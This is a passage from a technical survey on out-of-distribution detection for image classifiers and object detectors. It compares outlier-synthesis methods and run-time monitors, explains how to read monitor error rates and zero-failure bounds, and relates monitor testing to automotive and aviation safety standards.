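VOS trains the network on points close to the edge of the data, while corner fine-tuning uses points far outside it. Suppose a class has 40 independent, normally distributed neuron values. A typical vector lies about 6.3 standard deviations from the class mean, and the farthest one in 10,000 lies about 9 away. With tens of thousands of training vectors, each neuron's range extends about four standard deviations to either side of its mean, so a corner of the box lies about 25 standard deviations from the class mean.

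Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detectors, which draw a rectangle around each object in an image and name it. In one comparison, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar objects, VOS accepted 47.5% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.9% for the best earlier method. Detection accuracy was essentially unchanged. Part of the improvement may come from differences between photo collections, though. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) cites an analysis in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when the familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection.

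### Making outliers from training images

In work for the 2026 CVPR conference, Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers by damaging training images. The method, ASCOOD, first computes how each pixel affects the score of the true class and then changes the image in the direction that raises the score:

$$G=\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x},\qquad x'=x+\alpha G.$$

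With a large enough $\alpha$, the change destroys the object but leaves much of the background intact. The true class's score rises even as the object becomes unrecognisable, so the network is likely to be confident about an image that no longer shows the class. ASCOOD trains the network to give such images equal probabilities while it continues to learn the original ones. (The paper writes the loss as $\text{KL}(p,U)$, but the derivative it gives, $p_k-1/K$, belongs to cross-entropy with equal labels.)

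ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to a fixed mean and standard deviation, which fixes its length. This prevents the effect behind the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which the network becomes more confident simply because a feature vector is longer.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. For Waterbirds, the unfamiliar images have the same water or land backgrounds as the training images but do not show the birds. For aircraft and cars, they show vehicle models left out of training.

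| Method | Waterbirds | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 60.4 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 46.8 |
| VOS | 57.7 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 53.3 |
| ASCOOD | 11.4 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 29.9 |

Accuracy on familiar images changed by between −0.6 and +1.8 percentage points across seven datasets. The direction of the alteration mattered for cars. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it makes the outliers easier to recognise, and when Regmi did this, the network accepted 60.2% of unfamiliar cars. The share of unfamiliar aircraft it accepted rose only from 47.9% to 50.2%.

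A related method finds outliers inside the training images, so it needs no outside images. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes fine-tuning the network to respond less strongly to patches of background, which contain none of the objects the network has to recognise, in order to reduce overconfidence.

### Teaching a detector that look-alikes are background

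Object detectors already learn to ignore background, so they can be trained to treat unfamiliar objects as background instead of giving every class equal probability. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, extend their earlier work on YOLO, a family of fast detectors. They call it a hallucination when a detector reports a known class where there is only an unfamiliar object.

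To reduce the detector's hallucinations, the researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest categories that resemble the detector's classes without belonging to them, and checked the suggestions by hand. They collected about 2,000 images of these categories and removed any that contained an object from the detector's classes. They then fine-tuned the detector for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on these images and the original training set, treating everything in the new images as background.

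The table gives the number of false detections for a YOLO model trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving images. About 1,000 test images show objects similar to the known classes ("near"), and about 1,000 show less similar objects ("far"). The filter is a nearest-neighbour monitor.

| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 |
| Original with filter | 363 | 371 |
| Fine-tuned | 133 | 85 |
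| Fine-tuned with filter | 80 | 47 |

Fine-tuning removed more false detections than the filter did, but it lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by about one percentage point. The filter removed between 40% and 48% of the false detections both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore did little to reduce the filter's usefulness here, and a developer would gain from using both.

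Fine-tuning also worked on specific known failures. After the detector was fine-tuned on 100 images of horses, the number of pedestrians it falsely detected in about 900 other horse images fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. A tester who finds one kind of failure that the monitor misses could use this approach to repair it if similar images are available.

A YOLO model trained on everyday photographs still made some errors with both fine-tuning and the filter in place. It labelled a white tiger cub as a cat and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. Wu and colleagues attribute such errors to close visual similarity and to backgrounds that the network associates with a class.

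The same team also fine-tuned Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. They froze the layers that extract features and trained only the later parts. False detections on BDD-100K fell from 2,576 to 394 on near images and from 1,634 to 242 on far ones. This is encouraging for corner fine-tuning because it shows that changing only later layers can greatly reduce errors on real images. But the outliers used for fine-tuning were also real images, and the trainable part was much larger than a single linear layer.

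### Where each method puts its outliers

| Method | Position of the outliers | Training target | Do the monitored features change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner fine-tuning | Distant corners of a box in feature space | Equal probabilities | No |
| Outlier exposure | Borrowed images | Equal probabilities | Yes |
| VOS | Edge of each class in feature space | High energy | Yes |
| ASCOOD | Damaged training images | Equal probabilities | Yes |
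| Look-alike images, YOLO | Borrowed images close to known classes | Background | Yes, unless the developer freezes them |
| Look-alike images, Faster R-CNN | Borrowed images close to known classes | Background | Not in the frozen layers |

If the features change, the developer has to rebuild the boxes from the training data and repeat any tests of the old monitor. But changing the features lets the network learn to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Corner fine-tuning cannot do this, so it leaves any feature collapse in place.

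There is another trade-off in how close the outliers are to the known classes. Wu and colleagues compared look-alike categories chosen by how close their names were in meaning to the known classes. Fine-tuning with the closest categories reduced false detections on near images from 770 to 143, while the most distant reduced them to 226. But the closest categories also reduced accuracy more, with mean average precision falling from 26.3% to 24.6%, compared with 25.2% for the most distant.

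This result and the one for cars suggest that difficult outliers are often more useful for training than easy ones. The corner search ranks corners by distance from the data, which makes sense for finding places where the network extrapolates. Corners where the network is most confident, or ones closer to the training vectors, may be better for fine-tuning, but no published work has tested either option.

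### Refining the monitor instead

A developer can also make the monitor reject the empty space without changing the network. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding boxes to exclude unrealistic corners, but leave this for future work.

Cutting out corners one by one would be impractical. Removing one corner from a 40-neuron box leaves a shape that takes 40 overlapping boxes to cover exactly, each with a shorter range for a different neuron. Removing two corners can take up to 1,600 boxes.

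A simpler way is to use the BDD from the corner search, which already contains every unsupported corner. The monitor could encode each new feature vector as a bit string and reject it if the string is in the BDD. With 2 bits per neuron, a lookup takes at most 80 steps. This rule would exclude all of the roughly one trillion unsupported corners and would never reject a training image. Fine-tuning on 1,000 corners covers far less and still needs a second check at run time.

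Nearly all of the empty space lies outside the corners, and neither approach affects it. The developer could extend the lookup to every empty cell, but most ordinary new images would probably land in empty cells too. The monitor would then have to accept strings within some Hamming distance of a training string, which would make it resemble the activation-pattern monitor, with several bits per neuron.

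Splitting the data into more clusters removes empty space throughout the box. If two boxes replace one, and each side of the new boxes is 10% shorter, each has $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, of the original volume, so together they exclude at least 97% of it. But smaller boxes cause more false alarms, and every new box has its own $2^{40}$ corners.

Better use of a frozen network's features can sometimes achieve more than retraining. Lee and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance of each detected object's features from the known classes. They convert it to a score $S$ that is higher for familiar objects, then compare it with the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of familiar detections whose rectangles have a similar size and the same contact with the image border:

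$$u=\frac{1+\#\{i:r_i\le S\}}{n+1}.$$

The monitor rejects the object if $u$ is below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%. If the reference scores and the scores of new familiar objects come from the same distribution, the monitor will wrongly reject at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar objects in each group. The reference scores in this study came from the detector's own training images, so this condition may not hold exactly.

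For detectors trained on BDD-100K, the AUROC was 95.1% and 97.5% on two collections of unfamiliar objects. VOS, which retrains the detector, scored 86.9% and 88.5% on the same benchmark. The ranking would also work with the violation counts of Yahiaoui and colleagues. It would limit a box monitor's false alarms, but it would not exclude the empty corners.

### Rare but valid inputs

Both repairs can make the system worse on unusual inputs that the network would have handled correctly. If an unusually clear image of class C falls at (4, 4) in the two-neuron example, fine-tuning makes the network unsure about it, and a tighter monitor rejects it. In a driving system, such an image might show a pedestrian in unusual clothing. A detector that learned to treat unusual figures as background could ignore the person without any warning.

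Average accuracy can hide this harm because rare inputs make up little of a test set. Wu and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on small and partly hidden objects separately. With the closest look-alikes, mean average precision fell from 2.78% to 2.61% on small objects and from 6.61% to 6.22% on partly hidden ones, about the same relative decline as for all objects. These categories were already very difficult for the detector, so the results provide little evidence about rare objects that it used to recognise well.

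Rare inputs also make it harder to set a monitor's threshold. When the same team excluded atypical familiar objects from the calibration data for the fine-tuned YOLO model, the nearest-neighbour filter accepted 60% of near unfamiliar objects instead of 70%. But the tighter threshold would also reject more of the atypical objects. If a developer knows that some of these objects matter, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs, they can collect more examples and add them to the training data before building the boxes. The corners those examples occupy will then have support, so fine-tuning will leave them out.

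## What do the test results say about a deployed system?

Suppose a tester examines 1,000 empty corners and finds that the network is confidently wrong in 900 of them. This does not mean that the deployed system will fail on 90% of its inputs. The tester chose the corners for their distance from the training data, not for how often inputs fall there. If a share $P(c)$ of all inputs falls in corner $c$, and the network mispredicts a share $e(c)$ of those, the corners contribute

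$$\sum_c P(c)\,e(c)$$

to the system's failure rate. A corner search provides evidence about $e(c)$, and only when it produces images that people can label. It provides none about $P(c)$, which may be zero.

Recordings from the system's own camera can be used to estimate how often inputs fall in empty corners that the monitor accepts. If 2 in 10,000 recorded images do, and the network mislabels half of them, these corners account for about one missed failure per 10,000 inputs. Even if the network mislabels all of them, the corners account for no more than two.

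### Two error rates from one table

The invented counts below describe 10,000 labelled images from a system in normal use.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 9,500 | 200 | 9,700 |
| Prediction wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 9,560 | 440 | 10,000 |

The share of accepted inputs that the network mispredicts is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{60}{9{,}560}=0.63\%.$$

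This is the error rate that the rest of the system has to cope with. Without the monitor, it would be 3%. The share of mispredictions that the monitor accepts is

$$P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{60}{300}=20\%.$$

This measures how well the monitor does its job. It equals one minus the monitor's recall, the share of mispredictions it catches.

The error rate among accepted inputs can change even when the share of mispredictions that the monitor accepts stays the same. Suppose fog raises the number of mispredictions from 300 to 3,000, and the monitor still catches 80% of them with the same rate of false alarms. It now accepts 600 wrong predictions and about 6,860 right ones, so the error rate among accepted inputs rises to 8%, although the monitor still accepts 20% of mispredictions. An error rate measured on a test set with an unrealistic mix of easy and hard images therefore does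 not predict the error rate on the road.

The tester should also report false alarms. In the table, the monitor rejects 200 of 9,700 right predictions, or 2.1%.

### What zero failures can establish

The bound given earlier for simulated scenes also applies to samples from normal use. With no failures in $n$ independent samples, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing none. With one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

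The tester must sample from the group of inputs over which the rate is measured. To show that the network mispredicts fewer than one in a million accepted inputs, a tester needs about 3 million accepted inputs with checked labels, all of which the network predicts correctly. To show that the monitor accepts fewer than 1% of mispredictions, the tester needs about 300 mispredictions, all of which the monitor rejects. At the 3% error rate in the table, collecting 300 mispredictions takes about 10,000 labelled images.

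Video frames are rarely independent. A car that follows one lorry for ten minutes at 30 frames per second records 18,000 images, but they amount to little more than one observation of a lorry. Counting separate encounters instead of frames gives a smaller $n$ that is closer to the number of independent observations.

The rule doesn't apply to points sampled from corners, because they don't come from the system's normal inputs and have no labels. Even if the network behaved well at 10,000 corner points, the rule would give no limit on its failure rate in use.

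### Should a monitor look for errors or for unfamiliar data?

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the network errors they catch, and regard detecting unfamiliar data as only a stand-in for this goal. A monitor that rejects an unfamiliar image the network labels correctly makes the system less available without making it safer. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data will accept images that closely resemble the training data, including those the network mislabels.

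They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by a factor of 2, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. At a factor of 4, it fell to 37.9%. Anyone with the labels can check which predictions were wrong, but there is no clear factor at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.

The experiments paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with deliberate attacks. With two networks, this made 54 tests. First, a perfect detector was simulated, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In at least half of the tests with new classes, it still accepted more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

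The percentage of errors that a perfect detector accepts depends on the mix of images. When the unfamiliar images are of new classes, every error it accepts is an ordinary mistake on a familiar image. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images, of which the network mislabels 800, and 10,000 images of new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The detector accepts 800 of 10,800 errors, or 7.4%. With only 1,000 images of new classes, it accepts 800 of 1,800, or 44%. Unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer in most deployed systems than in these tests, which makes the argument stronger.

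Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching the network's errors or on detecting unfamiliar data. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar data. In a separate test, a simple version with one box per class caught 75% of errors on average when they built it from all the training images, and 77% when they left out the misclassified ones. About a third of its warnings were false alarms in both cases.

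*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also recommends that monitors reject misclassified images. In its tests of 45 classifiers on eight datasets, a simple baseline matched or beat more recent methods, so whether the field appears to be making progress can depend on the standard used.

### A different objection, and a reply

Li and colleagues accept that detecting unfamiliar data can be a worthwhile goal, but argue that the usual methods measure something else. These methods check either whether the feature vector is unusual or whether the network has low confidence in its choice of class, and neither check establishes whether the input came from a different source.

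Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how well any feature-based monitor could do. A real monitor has no access to the unfamiliar images during training. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult collection of new classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the images better.

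Confidence did no better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The problem also appeared in text. A language model that classifies how two sentences are related was right 96.3% of the time on familiar examples. With thresholds set to accept 95% of those examples, monitors based on the model's uncertainty accepted more than 90% of the examples from each of two other collections.

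The two critiques lead to different verdicts on some inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are often unsure about them. A confidence monitor will therefore reject some familiar photographs, which Li and colleagues count as a weakness. Rejecting such a photograph is correct by Guérin and colleagues' standard whenever the network has mislabelled it. Softmax confidence can thus be useful for detecting errors even if it is poor at detecting unfamiliar data.

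The strongest argument for OOD detection comes from safety engineering. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers make safety claims only for a system's operational design domain. If a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign, its safety evidence no longer applies, even if the network happens to classify the sign correctly. The $3/n$ rule is limited in the same way, since 3,000 daytime samples without a failure don't bound the failure rate at night. A monitor is useful here because it can detect when the system has left the conditions that its evidence covers.

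Engineers also look for unfamiliar data because they often can't measure errors directly. Naveed and colleagues note that true labels are often unavailable at run time, so engineers use changes in the data as a substitute.

This is a good reason to want OOD detection, but it does not show that current monitors provide it. If Li and colleagues are right, a monitor that uses the network's features may not detect that the car has left its domain. For conditions such as rain or location, a dedicated sensor may be more reliable. Testers lack labels at run time, but they have them before deployment and should use them to count errors. They can report the share of mispredictions inside the domain that the monitor accepts and, separately, the share of inputs from outside the domain that it accepts.

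Part of the disagreement is about what "out-of-distribution detection" means. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers an alternative definition, in which the aim is to detect inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This aim is much closer to catching errors.

### Why a good benchmark score leaves failures to find

OpenOOD, the benchmark behind the earlier comparison of box scores, pairs a familiar collection with several fixed collections of unfamiliar images. Its scores measure how well a monitor separates those images from familiar ones. Monitizer, the tool by Azeem and colleagues, also generates unfamiliar images by distorting familiar ones, and it reports a score for each kind of distortion. The table shows AUROC in percent for three of Monitizer's 19 monitors on a digit classifier, with the average added. KMNIST is a collection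 of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 89 | 62 | 61 |
| Digits with more contrast | 20 | 64 | 46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Rotated digits | 79 | 69 | 62 |
| KMNIST | 84 | 98 | 82 |
| Average | 54 | 79 | 61 |

GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of a gradient in the network, was the best of the 19 monitors on noise, but it scored nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than nearly every real digit. The Mahalanobis monitor has a respectable average, but a tester who tried noise would quickly find images that it accepts.

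Some of the scores may be wrong. Two other monitors in the full comparison use the energy and the largest class score respectively, which usually rank images in almost the same order. Their AUROCs should therefore be similar, but on every row above they add up to exactly 100, as they would if one monitor's score had the wrong sign. If GradNorm's score also had the wrong sign, correcting it would not make the monitor consistent, because its AUROC would become 100 on inverted digits and 11 on noise.

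A monitor could score high on every collection and still miss failures. Suppose it rates 98% of unfamiliar images as less familiar than every real digit, and the other 2% as more familiar than every real digit. Its AUROC is 98%, but any threshold that rejects the 2% also rejects every real digit. A search that learns to produce images like those 2% can find as many missed failures as the tester wants.

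A fixed benchmark is still useful for comparing monitors under the same conditions. To decide whether to deploy a monitor, a developer also needs its results at the threshold planned for deployment, on images and errors typical of the system.

### A monitor that checks a safety rule

Some evaluations test the monitor as part of a larger system. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns written safety requirements into monitors. These monitors check the network's outputs against a rule over time and do not compare inputs with the training data, so they are not OOD monitors. The rule in the test applied to any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. The network had to detect the object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

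One test ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 made difficult by rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor warned in 29 of those (93.5%). In one of these runs, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that an object it had been tracking had vanished.

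In both runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects that the detector labelled as pedestrians, so it did not cover this error. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. This would work in a simulator, which records what each object is. A car on the road would need another source for that information, such as a second sensor.

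Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same requirement that the monitor was built to check, so the 93.5% detection rate is little evidence of how well it detects other kinds of error. With only 31 failures, the result is also consistent with a true detection rate from about 79% to 99%. They designed the runs to be difficult, so the failure rate of 31 in 100 is not an estimate of how often the detector fails on the road.

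The ordinary runs produced no false alarms, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. The $3/n$ rule gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% of allowed error on one side, while their interval splits it between both sides. Either rate could be too high for a monitor that triggers emergency braking, which can itself cause an accident.

### Weighing safety against availability

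Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, evaluated a monitor that uses conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict when an object detector will miss something. It learns fuzzy rules, which allow an image to match a set of conditions to a degree. They used three measures, which simplify to counts from the table of outcomes:

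$$\text{safety gain}=\frac{\text{caught errors}}{n},\qquad \text{residual hazard}=\frac{\text{missed errors}}{n},\qquad \text{availability cost}=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}.$$

For the invented table above, these are 2.4%, 0.6% and 2%. A monitor is worth using if its safety gain times the harm from an error exceeds its availability cost times the harm from a false alarm. Both harms depend on what the system does after a warning, so the measures alone cannot determine them.

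Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with four others on driving photographs. The table shows their results for hazardous errors only, which they defined as failures to detect a stopped car ahead. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% | 283 |
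| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% | 179 |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% | 347 |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% | 160 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% | none caught |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by far the least, but it caught no hazardous errors. Its rates correspond to 13 missed errors and 84 false alarms among 2,626 images. On this test, it would not be worth using however one weighed the harms of missed errors and false alarms. The neural network monitor caught most of the hazardous errors but raised a false alarm on three-quarters of all images, which would make the car almost unusable.

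The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors did. Salvi and colleagues explain the low gain by saying that the detector was already reliable in those conditions, which left little to improve. But when they counted every missed object, not just stopped cars, the detector made errors on about 41% of images. The fuzzy monitor caught errors on 1.75% of images, while random warnings caught them on 20%.

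Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the detector's error rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor. In the table, the sum varies from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors may not all have been tested in exactly the same way.

### From image errors to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To build one, Salvi and colleagues had to convert errors on single images into a risk for the car. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and 10 images per second, so the car moves 1.1 metres per image and 0.22% of images involve a stopped car. Allowing for sampling error, they put the detector's rate of hazardous misses at 23%. The product is

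$$0.0022\times0.23\approx5.1\times10^{-4}\text{ per image}.$$

At 36,000 images an hour, this is about 18 misses an hour. The paper's calculation counts each miss as a crash. But the car's tracking software, as the paper describes it, remembers a detected object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash takes five more misses. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. Consecutive images are nearly identical, though, so the detector will often miss the same car many times in a row. A safety case needs measurements of how long these runs last, which counts of single images cannot provide.

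Counterexamples can support a safety case by helping developers set the monitor's threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends grouping failures by the conditions in which they occur, then testing around those conditions to see how a measurable quantity changes as the system becomes unsafe. For a box monitor, this quantity might be the distance from a feature vector to the nearest training vector. If errors on labelled test images become common beyond a distance of 12, the developer might set the threshold at 10. When the distance exceeds 10, the system could hand control to a simpler controller with verified safety properties, such as one that only brakes.

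The paper treats such thresholds as empirical evidence, not guarantees. A threshold fitted to one set of counterexamples will probably perform better on that set than on new ones, so the developer should check it on counterexamples that weren't used to fit it. The developer also needs normal recordings to measure the false alarms it causes.

### Do safety standards require tests of the monitor?

The most relevant standard for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. Its safety process includes monitoring AI behaviour at run time, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that the standard also requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how well the model generalises. But the standard sets objectives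 without prescribing methods. It is unclear from these two papers whether it requires a separate test of the monitor.

Test results apply more directly to an older standard, ISO 26262. According to Yang and Wang, it requires independent safety mechanisms to control risks with sufficient diagnostic coverage, meaning that they detect a large enough share of failures. If a developer uses a monitor as one of these mechanisms, the safety case needs evidence of that share. For prediction errors, it is one minus the share of mispredictions that the monitor accepts.

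*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises aviation certification guidance as requiring systems to supervise their operating conditions and check that those conditions match the training distribution. This requirement makes a monitor necessary but does not specify how to test it. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) calls for stress tests of monitoring functions with simulated anomalies and out-of-range inputs, but it is a proposal, not a standard.

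A test of the monitor also needs a pass threshold. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Without those rates, a developer who finds that the monitor accepts 20% of mispredictions cannot tell whether it has passed.
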